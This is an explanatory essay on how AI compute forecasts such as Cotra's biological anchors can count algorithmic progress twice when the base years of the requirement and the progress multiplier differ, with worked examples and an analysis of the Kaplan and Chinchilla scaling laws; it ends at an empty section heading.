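# Double counting algorithmic progress when combining AI compute estimates from different years

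## How compute forecasts turn a training requirement into a date

To forecast when a given kind of AI system will arrive, a compute forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train the system, projects how much a well-funded developer could buy in each coming year, and finds the first year in which the developer could buy enough. Ajeya Cotra produced the best-known forecast of this kind, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would affect the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Cotra quantified this as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of 25.

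Forecasters measure the size of a training run by the number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. They write these large totals using powers of ten, so 3e34 means a 3 followed by 34 zeros. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, or OOM, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3. Cotra estimates that the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 1e23 FLOP.

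A modern AI system is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run feeds the network examples and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. A bigger network takes more FLOP per example and usually needs more examples, so training it takes more FLOP in total.

A model's error falls fairly predictably as its training run gets bigger. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this error from the model's size, training data or compute. Researchers train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to sizes that nobody has trained yet. Cotra used a related formula for the amount of data that a network of a given size needs. Such formulas are based on models built with the methods of particular years, which is easy to forget when looking only at the equation.

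Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the best method needs 4e22 FLOP to reach some test score in one year and 1e22 in a later year, the progress multiplier between those years is 4. Forecasters therefore track both physical compute, which is the FLOP that chips actually perform, and effective compute, which is physical compute times the progress multiplier since a chosen base year. With the earlier year as the base, a run of 1e25 physical FLOP in the later year counts as 4e25 effective FLOP, because the old methods would have needed 4e25 FLOP to achieve the same result. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly describes effective compute as available computation adjusted for how efficiently developers can use it.

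### The threshold rule

Three quantities are enough to state the rule that these forecasts share. R(b) is the training requirement with the algorithms of year b, the base year. C(t) is the physical compute that a developer can afford in year t. A(b,t) is the progress multiplier from year b to year t, which equals 1 when the two years are the same. The forecast date is the first year t in which

C(t) × A(b,t) ≥ R(b).

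The left side is effective compute and the right side is the training requirement, both measured in terms of year b's algorithms. Dividing both sides by A(b,t) gives an equivalent version, C(t) ≥ R(b) / A(b,t), which leaves physical compute unadjusted and lowers the requirement each year. Cotra uses this second version, shifting her distribution over possible requirements toward lower FLOP levels as time passes. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, a later forecast from a research group that tracks AI trends, adjusts compute instead. It combines investment with hardware price performance to estimate "physical FLOP" and then adjusts that figure for algorithmic progress. Both versions give the same date, as long as the forecaster applies the multiplier only once.

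A training requirement is ambiguous unless it includes the year of the algorithms it assumes, just as an old price is ambiguous without the year of its dollars. Suppose a system requires 3e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two years. With 2026 algorithms, the same system would require an eighth as much, or a little under 4e33 FLOP. Someone who sees only "3e34" can't tell whether to apply six years of progress or none, and the two readings differ by nearly an order of magnitude. This problem comes up often in practice because later estimates use later base years.

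The earliest forecasts of this kind avoided double counting because they left out the computation needed to find the right program. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted when human-level AI would arrive from the number of operations per second in a human brain. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s. A brain's speed does not depend on the state of machine learning, so a threshold based on it has no base year. But a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program to run. Cotra told Filan that the older forecasts had underestimated the computation needed to find that program, and that her report's main addition was to estimate it. That amount depends heavily on how good the search methods are, so an estimate of it has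 to be tied to a particular year.

### The requirement in Cotra's model

Cotra splits the forecast into two parts. The first, which she calls "2020 training computation requirements", is a probability distribution over R(2020). The second is affordability, which covers both C(t) and A(2020,t).

For the first half she uses six "biological anchors", each of which estimates the computation needed to train a transformative model from a different amount of computation in nature. Two of them count FLOP directly. The lifetime anchor multiplies a brain's roughly 1e15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds (32 years) a person takes to reach full productivity, which gives 1e24 FLOP. The evolution anchor adds up the activity of every nervous system in our ancestry. That activity was about 1e25 FLOP per second, mostly in creatures about as intelligent as a nematode worm, and it lasted 1e16 seconds, which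 gives 1e41 FLOP.

The other four anchors estimate a model's size first and then work out what it would cost to train. The formula in Cotra is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a human takes in in one second. P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the data formula above, with an exponent α of roughly 0.8, so the amount of data needed grows somewhat more slowly than the network. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback on every word, but a model learning to run a long project might wait months. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she gave the neural network anchor three versions, with median horizons of about 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. In all three, F is centred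 on 1e16 and P on about 3e14. For the medium version, which has a median of 3e34 FLOP, those figures imply roughly 1e14 training episodes of a working day each. The genome anchor keeps the same F and a long horizon but cuts P to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome.

The medians and weights below come from Part 3 of Cotra's report, and the last two columns come from her progress forecast in Part 4. The ceiling is the largest total improvement she allows after 2020.

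| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Progress ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOM |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 2 years | 4 OOM |
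| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOM |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that the true requirement exceeds all six. Summaries of the report vary a little; Epoch AI's illustrated guide gives 1e32 and 1e37 for the short and long horizons and weights them at 15% and 20%.

Cotra's training requirements depend on the year they were made, even though the underlying biological figures do not, because she adjusts each anchor for the state of the field in 2020. For the lifetime anchor, the biological figure is 1e24, and the median in the table is four OOM higher. Three of those OOM allow for how much less efficiently machines learned than people did. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on text that a human would need about a hundred lifetimes to read. The fourth comes from discounting low values, because if so small a run were enough, some company would probably have done it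 already. The neural network anchors assume a model running at ten times the brain's FLOP per second, again because of how good architectures were at the time, and they take their ratio of computation to parameters from the networks of the day. Someone repeating the exercise in a later year would start from the same biological figures but could well get a different R.

The base year is also slightly less exact than its label suggests, because Cotra's definition gives researchers about two to five years to design the architecture and training run, starting from what the field knew in 2020. R(2020) therefore already includes some ordinary engineering, though nobody can say exactly how much. Cotra states explicitly that her distribution holds only for 2020 architectures and algorithms, and that the distributions for later years should be shifted toward less compute.

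### Affordability

Physical compute is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar. Cotra starts both projections in 2025, when she expected a dollar to buy 4e17 FLOP, and assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it levels off after falling by about six OOM. She expected part of the near-term improvement to come from chips built for deep learning, including a factor of about 2 from using 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic. She counts that gain as hardware progress, although it could equally be called a change of method, so it should not be counted again in A. In 2022 she raised the 2025 figure almost tenfold, to 3.8e18, partly because she realized she had priced an ageing chip at retail rental rates.

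Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. She based the 2040 figure on the finances of the big technology companies, which held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and could perhaps borrow several times that against their market value. She guessed that such a company could put hundreds of billions into a transformative project, with computation for the final run taking between a tenth and a half of the total. Hundredfold growth over fifteen years means spending doubles roughly every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, a level she chose with the Manhattan and Apollo projects in mind. Once spending reaches the cap, it grows with that economy at 3% a year.

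The forecast date depends heavily on how fast compute prices fall and spending grows. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* substituted the median answers of skilled forecasters from a 2022 tournament, who expected prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. With Cotra's training requirements unchanged, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

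Cotra's main source for the progress multiplier was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The paper measured how much less compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified photographs from the ImageNet collection. Hernandez and Brown retrained a handful of leading open-source models released through 2019, stopping each one when it reached AlexNet's accuracy. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, and the compute required halved about every 16 months over the period. Cotra also had a second-hand summary of Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), an older survey that suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

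Cotra then slowed these rates to the halving times of two to three and a half years in the table. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score that many people can work on directly, whereas nobody can measure progress on a transformative model that does not exist yet. Gains would have to carry over from other tasks, and halving the total might take separate advances in vision, language and movement. Hadshar estimates that the adjustment is a factor of about 1.7. Cotra acknowledged that it was a judgement call. She had spent less time on this component than on any other part of the model, and her rate proved too slow, as Astral Codex Ten points out. The ceilings on further improvement are also judgements. She reasoned that if an anchor implies that training already takes little compute, there should be less room to reduce it, so the lifetime anchor gets up to 2 OOM of further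 improvement and the evolution anchor gets up to 5.

Under this rule, the medium-horizon anchor's requirement of 3e34 FLOP is met around 2044. By 2040, prices have halved six times since 2025, so a dollar buys about 2.6e19 FLOP and a $100 billion run uses 2.6e30 physical FLOP. Twenty years of algorithmic progress, halving the compute needed every two years, gives a multiplier of about 1,000, which is the 3 OOM ceiling. Effective compute is then about 2.6e33 FLOP, short of the requirement by a factor of 12. Because the multiplier can grow no further, hardware and spending have to cover the rest, which takes about four more years at the trend rates. The run would then cost nearly $400 billion, just under the GDP cap. The same arithmetic gives about 2036 for the short horizon and the early 2060s for the long one.

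Cotra's actual model combines the anchors' full distributions by weight, instead of using medians. According to Epoch AI, it puts the chance that a transformative model is affordable at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise. If the requirement lies beyond the evolution anchor, she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century. *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that released the report, described the individual numbers as still very much in flux.

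Cotra told Filan that she uses the date when the training computation becomes affordable as a stand-in for the date when transformative AI is built, knowing that this could be too late or too early. A collection of specialised systems might transform the economy before any single model could, or a developer might have the computation but lack the data and training environments to use it.

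## What the double count is

The threshold rule only works if the training requirement and the progress multiplier start from the same year. R(2023), for example, should be compared with C(t) × A(2023,t). A forecaster who compares it with C(t) × A(2020,t) counts the progress between 2020 and 2023 twice, once in the lower requirement and again in the higher effective compute.

Progress multipliers chain together, which makes the mistake easy to isolate:

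A(2020,t) = A(2020,2023) × A(2023,t).

With a 2023 requirement, the forecast should include only A(2023,t). The extra factor A(2020,2023) is spurious and multiplies effective compute in every year of the forecast.

In a summary of Tom Davidson's later compute forecast, Open Philanthropy suggests that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A forecaster can use that tenfold gain to lower the compute requirement or to raise effective compute, but doing both counts it twice.

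This mistake is easy to make when updating an old forecast. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper, which found a better way to divide a training budget between a bigger network and more data. In the comments under nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that the finding should shorten timelines, since any level of performance now took less compute than earlier projections had implied. Jacob Hilton replied that this depended on whether the finding amounted to several years of progress beyond what one had already expected, and he didn't think it came close. A multiplier for algorithmic progress that starts in 2020 already allows for discoveries of this kind. If the forecaster also lowers the compute requirement because of Chinchilla and leaves the multiplier alone, the forecast counts the same discovery twice.

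### A worked example

Suppose a transformative system requires 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, the largest training run of 2023 uses 3e25 FLOP, physical compute grows 4x a year, and algorithms improve 3x a year. The 1e32 figure is made up, but the others are close to published ones. *Takeoff speeds update*, which revises Davidson's forecast using newer data, gives roughly 3e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, growth of 4x to 5x a year for physical compute, and about 3x a year for algorithms.

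Effective compute therefore grows 12x a year. It starts at 3e25 and has to reach 1e32, about 3.3 million times as much. Six years of growth at that rate multiplies it by about 3.0 million, so the forecast date is just after the start of 2029.

Now suppose the forecaster keeps the 2023 requirement but starts the multiplier in 2020. Three extra years at 3x a year introduce a spurious factor of 27, so the 2023 run counts as 8.1e26 effective FLOP. Effective compute then only has to grow by a factor of about 123,000 to meet the requirement, which takes 4.7 years. The forecast date becomes September 2027, about 16 months too early.

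| Start of year | Physical compute (FLOP) | Multiplier since 2023 | Correct effective compute | Multiplier since 2020 | Double-counted effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.0e25 | 1 | 3.0e25 | 27 | 8.1e26 |
| 2025 | 4.8e26 | 9 | 4.3e27 | 243 | 1.2e29 |
| 2027 | 7.7e27 | 81 | 6.2e29 | 2,187 | 1.7e31 |
| 2028 | 3.1e28 | 243 | 7.5e30 | 6,561 | 2.0e32 |
| 2029 | 1.2e29 | 729 | 9.0e31 | 19,683 | 2.4e33 |

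The mistake is easiest to see in the row for 2023. Algorithms from 2023 can't be 27 times better than themselves, so a multiplier applied to a 2023 requirement has to equal 1 in that year.

The forecaster could correctly keep the 2020 multiplier by converting the requirement to 2020 algorithms as well, which means multiplying 1e32 by 27 to get 2.7e33 FLOP. The last column of the table falls just short of 2.7e33 at the start of 2029. This is the same date as in the correct calculation, because the factor of 27 is now on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

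### How far the date moves

Let g be the yearly growth of effective compute in OOM. In the example it is log10(12), or about 1.08. If growth is steady, the correct date is

t = 2023 + [log10 R(2023) − log10 C(2023)] / g.

The double count subtracts log10 A(2020,2023) from the expression in brackets, because effective compute starts that much closer to the requirement. The forecast date therefore moves earlier by

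shift in years = log10 A(2020,2023) / g.

The shift is the time effective compute takes to grow by the spurious factor. A factor of 27 is 1.43 OOM, which takes 1.33 years at 1.08 OOM per year. With steady growth, the shift doesn't depend on the requirement or the size of the 2023 run, so it would be the same for a requirement of 1e29 or 1e38.

If algorithms improve at the same rate before and after 2023, the formula for the shift simplifies to the number of years between the two base years times the share of effective compute growth that comes from algorithms. In the example, algorithms contribute 0.48 of the 1.08 OOM a year, or 44%, and 44% of three years is again 1.33 years. Under this assumption, a three-year mismatch moves the date by at most three years, and by the full three only if physical compute has stopped growing.

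The shift can be larger when progress slows down, because the spurious factor depends on past progress and g depends on future growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model a world where investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in investment would slow algorithmic progress too. If both rates in the example halve in OOM terms after 2023, the factor of 27 stays the same, g drops to 0.54, and the shift doubles to about 2.7 years. If growth changes partway through the forecast, the shift depends on the growth between the mistaken date and the correct one.

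### The four premises

Someone who accuses a forecast of double counting, and says that its date is too early as a result, is relying on four claims:

1. The training requirement reflects algorithms from after 2020.
2. The progress multiplier starts in 2020.
3. The gains in the requirement and the gains in the multiplier are the same gains.
4. Nothing else in the forecast offsets them.

Claims 1 to 3 show that the forecast counts some progress twice. If claim 4 is false, the forecast date could still be right, or even too late.

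**The requirement reflects later algorithms.** This is false if the forecaster calculated the requirement from 2020 methods but published it later. The publication date is weak evidence of which algorithms a requirement assumes, and even an explicit label can be misleading. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's median requirement for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, the interactive version of the model uses the same 1e36, but with the label "FLOP with 2022 algorithms". If algorithms improve 3x a year, the two requirements differ by a factor of 9. At the 1.3x a year that Davidson expected, according to Astral Codex Ten, they differ by a factor of less than 2.

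A newer method can also raise the requirement. Nostalgebraist pointed out that Chinchilla does this to Cotra's forecast, because she fixes the number of parameters by comparison with the brain. Her formula has training data growing with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, whereas Chinchilla implies that the two should grow in proportion. Hilton calculated that for a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day, the change multiplies the training computation by 10. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) explained that a more efficient scaling law lowers the requirement if the forecaster starts from a target error, but can raise it if the forecaster starts from a fixed model size. In the second case, the newer requirement includes no saving that could be counted twice.

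The multiplier starts in 2020. Its start year is the year in which it equals 1. The formula or code is the place to check this, since the surrounding text may use a different year. In Epoch AI's direct approach model, a footnote ties the requirement to 2023 algorithms, while the formula in the appendix starts counting progress in 2022.

*Takeoff speeds update* counts algorithmic progress consistently, using 2022 as the base year throughout. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3e25 FLOP to train. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year since 2022 raises that to about 5e26 effective FLOP. The post compares current models on this scale with a requirement of 2e32, also in terms of 2022 algorithms. The adjustment from 3e25 to 5e26 is necessary, and doesn't count progress twice, because the requirement does not include progress since 2022.

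A gain is double counted only if both numbers include it, and two numbers can cover the same years but describe different improvements. Suppose a forecaster updates a 2020 compute requirement only to account for Chinchilla. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* equates the Chinchilla finding to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress, which is a factor of roughly 2 to 4 at 3x a year. The updated requirement does not reflect the rest of the factor of 27, so the forecaster is right to credit that progress. Only the overlap is double counted, and it moves the forecast date by four to seven months instead of 16.

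There might be no overlap. A scaling law describes pre-training, the main run in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Developers then improve the model through post-training, for example by teaching it to reason at length before answering. If the requirement came from a pre-training law and the multiplier measured only post-training gains, multiplying them would be valid even for gains made before 2023. In practice some overlap is likely, because published rates mostly measure pre-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys these estimates and concludes that none fully captures post-training, because developers disclose so little about the computation it uses.

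Some methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a multiplier measured on small models may differ from the saving for a run that requires 1e32 FLOP. The double count would still exist, but its size would be uncertain.

**Nothing offsets them.** The obvious offset would be a compute requirement that is too high for some other reason. For instance, Epoch AI calls the result of its direct approach a soft upper bound, because developers may find something more efficient than training large models to imitate human reasoning. If a forecaster used such a bound as a best guess, the excess could cancel a double count.

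However, Epoch AI has already adjusted for this. Its model compresses the distribution of requirements toward 1e25 FLOP, multiplying each requirement's distance from that point in OOM by 5/7, so a requirement of 1e32 becomes 1e30. This 2 OOM correction is larger than the 1.43 OOM in the worked example, so anyone who defends the forecast by calling the requirement an upper bound has to explain why the bound is still too high after the correction. The model also shifts probability toward higher requirements because past training runs, up to about 1e25 FLOP, did not produce transformative AI. This shift should mostly affect requirements close to 1e25 and have little effect on a requirement of 1e32.

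A progress rate that is too low can be a much bigger offset. In the worked example, suppose algorithms improve 3x a year but the forecaster assumes 1.3x and also starts the multiplier in 2020. The spurious factor is then only 2.2, effective compute grows 5.2x a year, and the forecast date is 2031.6, more than two and a half years after the correct date despite the double count. If the forecaster then corrects only the progress rate, the date moves to 2027.7, which is too early.

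### Errors that look similar

Assuming too high a progress rate can have the same effect on the forecast date as a double count. In the worked example, a forecaster who used the correct base year but assumed 6x a year instead of 3x would also arrive at 2027.7. But the multiplier for 2023 would be 1 with the high rate and 27 with the double count. The error from a high rate starts at zero and grows each year, while a double count inflates effective compute by a constant factor. Cotra similarly described her 2022 correction to computing prices as a one-time increase rather than a change in rate.

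It's hard to say which rates are too high, because the evidence is so poor. The Epoch AI survey lists central estimates for language models from 3x to 20x a year, and its author's best guess is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x by tracking the models that reached given levels of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The evidence is poor partly because these studies compare models from different developers. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains that this could bias the estimates in either direction, since the developers with the most data may also have the best algorithms, or a developer with better algorithms may see less need for more data. Using 10x a year where a critic prefers 3x is not double counting,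 but a higher rate does make any double count larger. At 10x a year, counting three years of progress twice puts the result off by a factor of 1,000.

Cotra's own forecast used matching base years but erred in the other direction. Its growth rate was too low, so its date was much too late. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a comparison with Epoch AI's data, reports that effective compute grew 10.7x a year, while she had expected about 3.6x. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved 3x a year instead of the 1.3x she expected.

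Using old data to estimate a rate is also fine. Epoch AI's direct approach starts with an estimate of 0.4 OOM of progress a year from a study of image recognition systems, then adjusts for how progress toward transformative AI might differ. The study covers years before the forecast's base year, but its data only determine the slope of the projection. Similarly, a driver who covered 60 miles in the past hour can use that speed to estimate when she will arrive, as long as she doesn't subtract the same 60 miles from the distance still to go. Algorithms may not keep improving at the old rate, but that is a separate issue from double counting.

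Price trends can cause a different kind of double counting. C(t) should depend on the price of a FLOP. The price of reaching a given level of AI performance falls faster, because better algorithms reduce the number of FLOP needed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, who separated the two effects by dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They used only open models, to control for competition between sellers, and found algorithmic progress of about 3x a year. A forecaster who based C(t) on the price of performance and then applied a progress multiplier would count each future year's algorithmic gains twice. In the worked example, this error would raise apparent growth from 12x to 36x a year and move the date to about 2027.2. Checking that the multiplier equals 1 in 2023 would not catch the error, because the base years could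 still match.

Cotra's hardware gain from 8-bit arithmetic carries the same risk on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's model does too, since it counts quantization (storing and processing numbers with fewer digits) among its gains from specialized hardware.

Omitted progress is the reverse of the double count. It occurs when a forecaster compares R(2020) with C(t) × A(2023,t), which leaves out the gains from 2020 to 2023. In the worked example, the requirement with 2020 algorithms is 2.7e33 FLOP, and starting the multiplier in 2023 gives a date of about 2030.4, which is 16 months too late. A forecaster trying to avoid the double count can easily make this mistake by moving the multiplier's start to 2023, which is only right if the requirement already reflects 2023 algorithms.

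A forecaster can also leave out algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* extrapolates the physical compute in training runs, starting from a doubling time of six months, and states that the trend does not address algorithmic progress. That is a sensible way to project C(t). But a reader who used the curve to find when compute reaches 2.7e33 FLOP would be counting only growth in physical compute, and with the growth rates in the example would not reach that figure until 2036.

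## What a scaling law from after 2020 already contains

The two scaling laws that matter most for language models are one from 2020 and the Chinchilla law from 2022, which Epoch AI's direct approach uses. If a compute requirement is based on the Chinchilla law, the amount of progress since 2020 that it already includes depends on how much compute the Chinchilla finding saves and on whether the forecaster holds performance or model size fixed.

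### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Both laws predict a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one resource was scarce, the loss followed a power law in that resource:

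L(N) = (8.8e13 / N)^0.076 when parameters are scarce,

L(D) = (5.4e13 / D)^0.095 when data is scarce.

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that convert tokens into numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%. Neither formula includes a minimum loss, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must level off somewhere above zero.

Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide training compute between model size and text had more influence than their formulas. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP, because processing each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and working out the adjustments takes another 4. Kaplan and colleagues found that N should grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times bigger on only 1.8 times as much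 text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First they took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results. The exponent on model size was 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, against Kaplan's 0.73. Model size and data should therefore grow about equally, each roughly tripling when compute increases tenfold.

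Much of the disagreement comes from the learning rate, which sets how much the network is adjusted at each step. Developers lower it during a run on a schedule set in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through a long run as if it were the result of a shorter one. But a run stopped partway misses the small final adjustments, so it ends with a higher loss than a run planned to be short. This error was largest for the shortest runs, which are the ones a small budget calls for, so the best amount of data looked too high at small budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the same problem made losses on small datasets too high, so the curve for L(D) fell too steeply. Kaplan's models were also much smaller. Many had under 100 million parameters, whereas most of DeepMind's had more than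 500 million.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training.
- E is the loss that a perfect model would still have, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. A sets its size and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, with B and β playing the same roles for data.

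The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. (This A has nothing to do with the progress multiplier A(b,t), nor this α with the exponent in Cotra's data formula.)

To test the law, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also beat the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's release.

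### The saving at Gopher's level

The MMLU scores compare two models at equal compute. A progress multiplier instead measures the difference in compute at equal performance, which the fitted law can provide.

Start with Gopher's loss. Putting N = 2.8e11 and D = 3e11 into the formula gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993.

The shortage of data adds nearly five times as much to Gopher's loss as the shortage of parameters, so Gopher was far too large for the amount of data it was trained on. The same formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937.

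Next, find the cheapest run that reaches 1.993. Since compute is proportional to N times D, 1% more parameters costs the same as 1% more data. In the cheapest run both must also reduce the loss by the same amount, or the developer could save money by trading one for the other. That condition is

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The two terms have to add up to 0.303, which is Gopher's loss minus E. The condition divides this into 0.137 for parameters and 0.166 for data. Solving each term separately gives

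N = (406.4 / 0.137)^(1/0.34) ≈ 1.63e10,

D = (410.7 / 0.166)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.31e12.

A model of 16 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens should therefore match Gopher. It would take 6ND = 1.28e23 FLOP. By the same shortcut Gopher took 5.04e23, so the saving is a factor of 3.9. (DeepMind's more detailed count for Gopher is 5.76e23, but the comparison is only fair if both runs use the same method.)

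At 3x a year, a factor of 3.9 is about 15 months of algorithmic progress. The factor is an extrapolation, because nobody trained the 16-billion-parameter model in this calculation, and the fixed-budget runs stopped at 3e21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Gopher's compute. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that Gopher and Chinchilla were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

Comparing those two models does not isolate the effect of the split either, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data. The calculation avoids this problem by putting both runs through one formula with the same constants.

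### The replication dispute

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fitted formula and got different constants. DeepMind had not released the underlying data, so they reconstructed it from a chart in DeepMind's paper. The chart showed each run as a dot, with its position giving model size and compute and its colour giving loss. They extracted the dots from the image file and matched each colour to the scale. They recovered 245 of more than 400 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01, and excluded five outliers from their main fit.

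They found two causes for the mismatch. The first was rounding. Comments in the paper's source file give β as 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The second was that DeepMind's optimiser averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that it stopped before reaching the best fit. The DeepMind team confirmed this second mistake, which also explains why the original confidence intervals were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

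The dispute barely changes the advice to developers. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Chinchilla's own ratio of 20. The corrected fit implies about 20, in agreement with DeepMind's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the guidance robust. But the new constants halve the saving. The last four rows of this table come from repeating the Gopher calculation with each set of constants.

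| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Parameters in cheapest match for Gopher | 16 billion | 23 billion | 47 billion |
| Tokens in cheapest match for Gopher | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
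| Compute saved at Gopher's loss | 3.9x | 3.1x | 2.0x |
| Compute saved with a budget 100 times larger | 21x | 15x | 7x |

In the refitted law, more of Gopher's loss is the unavoidable part E, and the shortage of data accounts for only 0.132 instead of 0.251, so fixing that shortage helps less. The refit is the better guide because it corrects a known error, but its constants are also imprecise. The standard error on B is more than half of B. A factor of 2 to 4 is a reasonable summary, and it happens to match the 8 to 16 months of progress that Epoch AI attributes to Chinchilla.

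The table's last row makes the saving harder to summarize with a single number. It starts from Gopher, multiplies the compute budget by 100 and divides it between parameters and data as Kaplan recommended, which gives a model of 8 trillion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. The same loss can be reached with 7 to 21 times less compute. The saving grows with the budget because following Kaplan's recommendation leaves the amount of data further and further below the optimum. At a budget of 1e32 FLOP, the same calculation gives a saving of 1,800x to 20,000x.

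Those last figures can't be taken at face value, because no developer would have followed Kaplan's advice through eight more orders of magnitude without noticing that something was wrong. *Is the scaling race finally on* recounts that even the old laws implied scaling would become less effective not far beyond GPT-3, which was a hint of the problem. If the Chinchilla law gives a requirement of 1e32, the compute needed for the same performance "with 2020 algorithms" depends on how soon an imaginary developer in 2020 would have corrected the mistake, and that can't be derived from a scaling law.

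### When the same discovery raises the requirement

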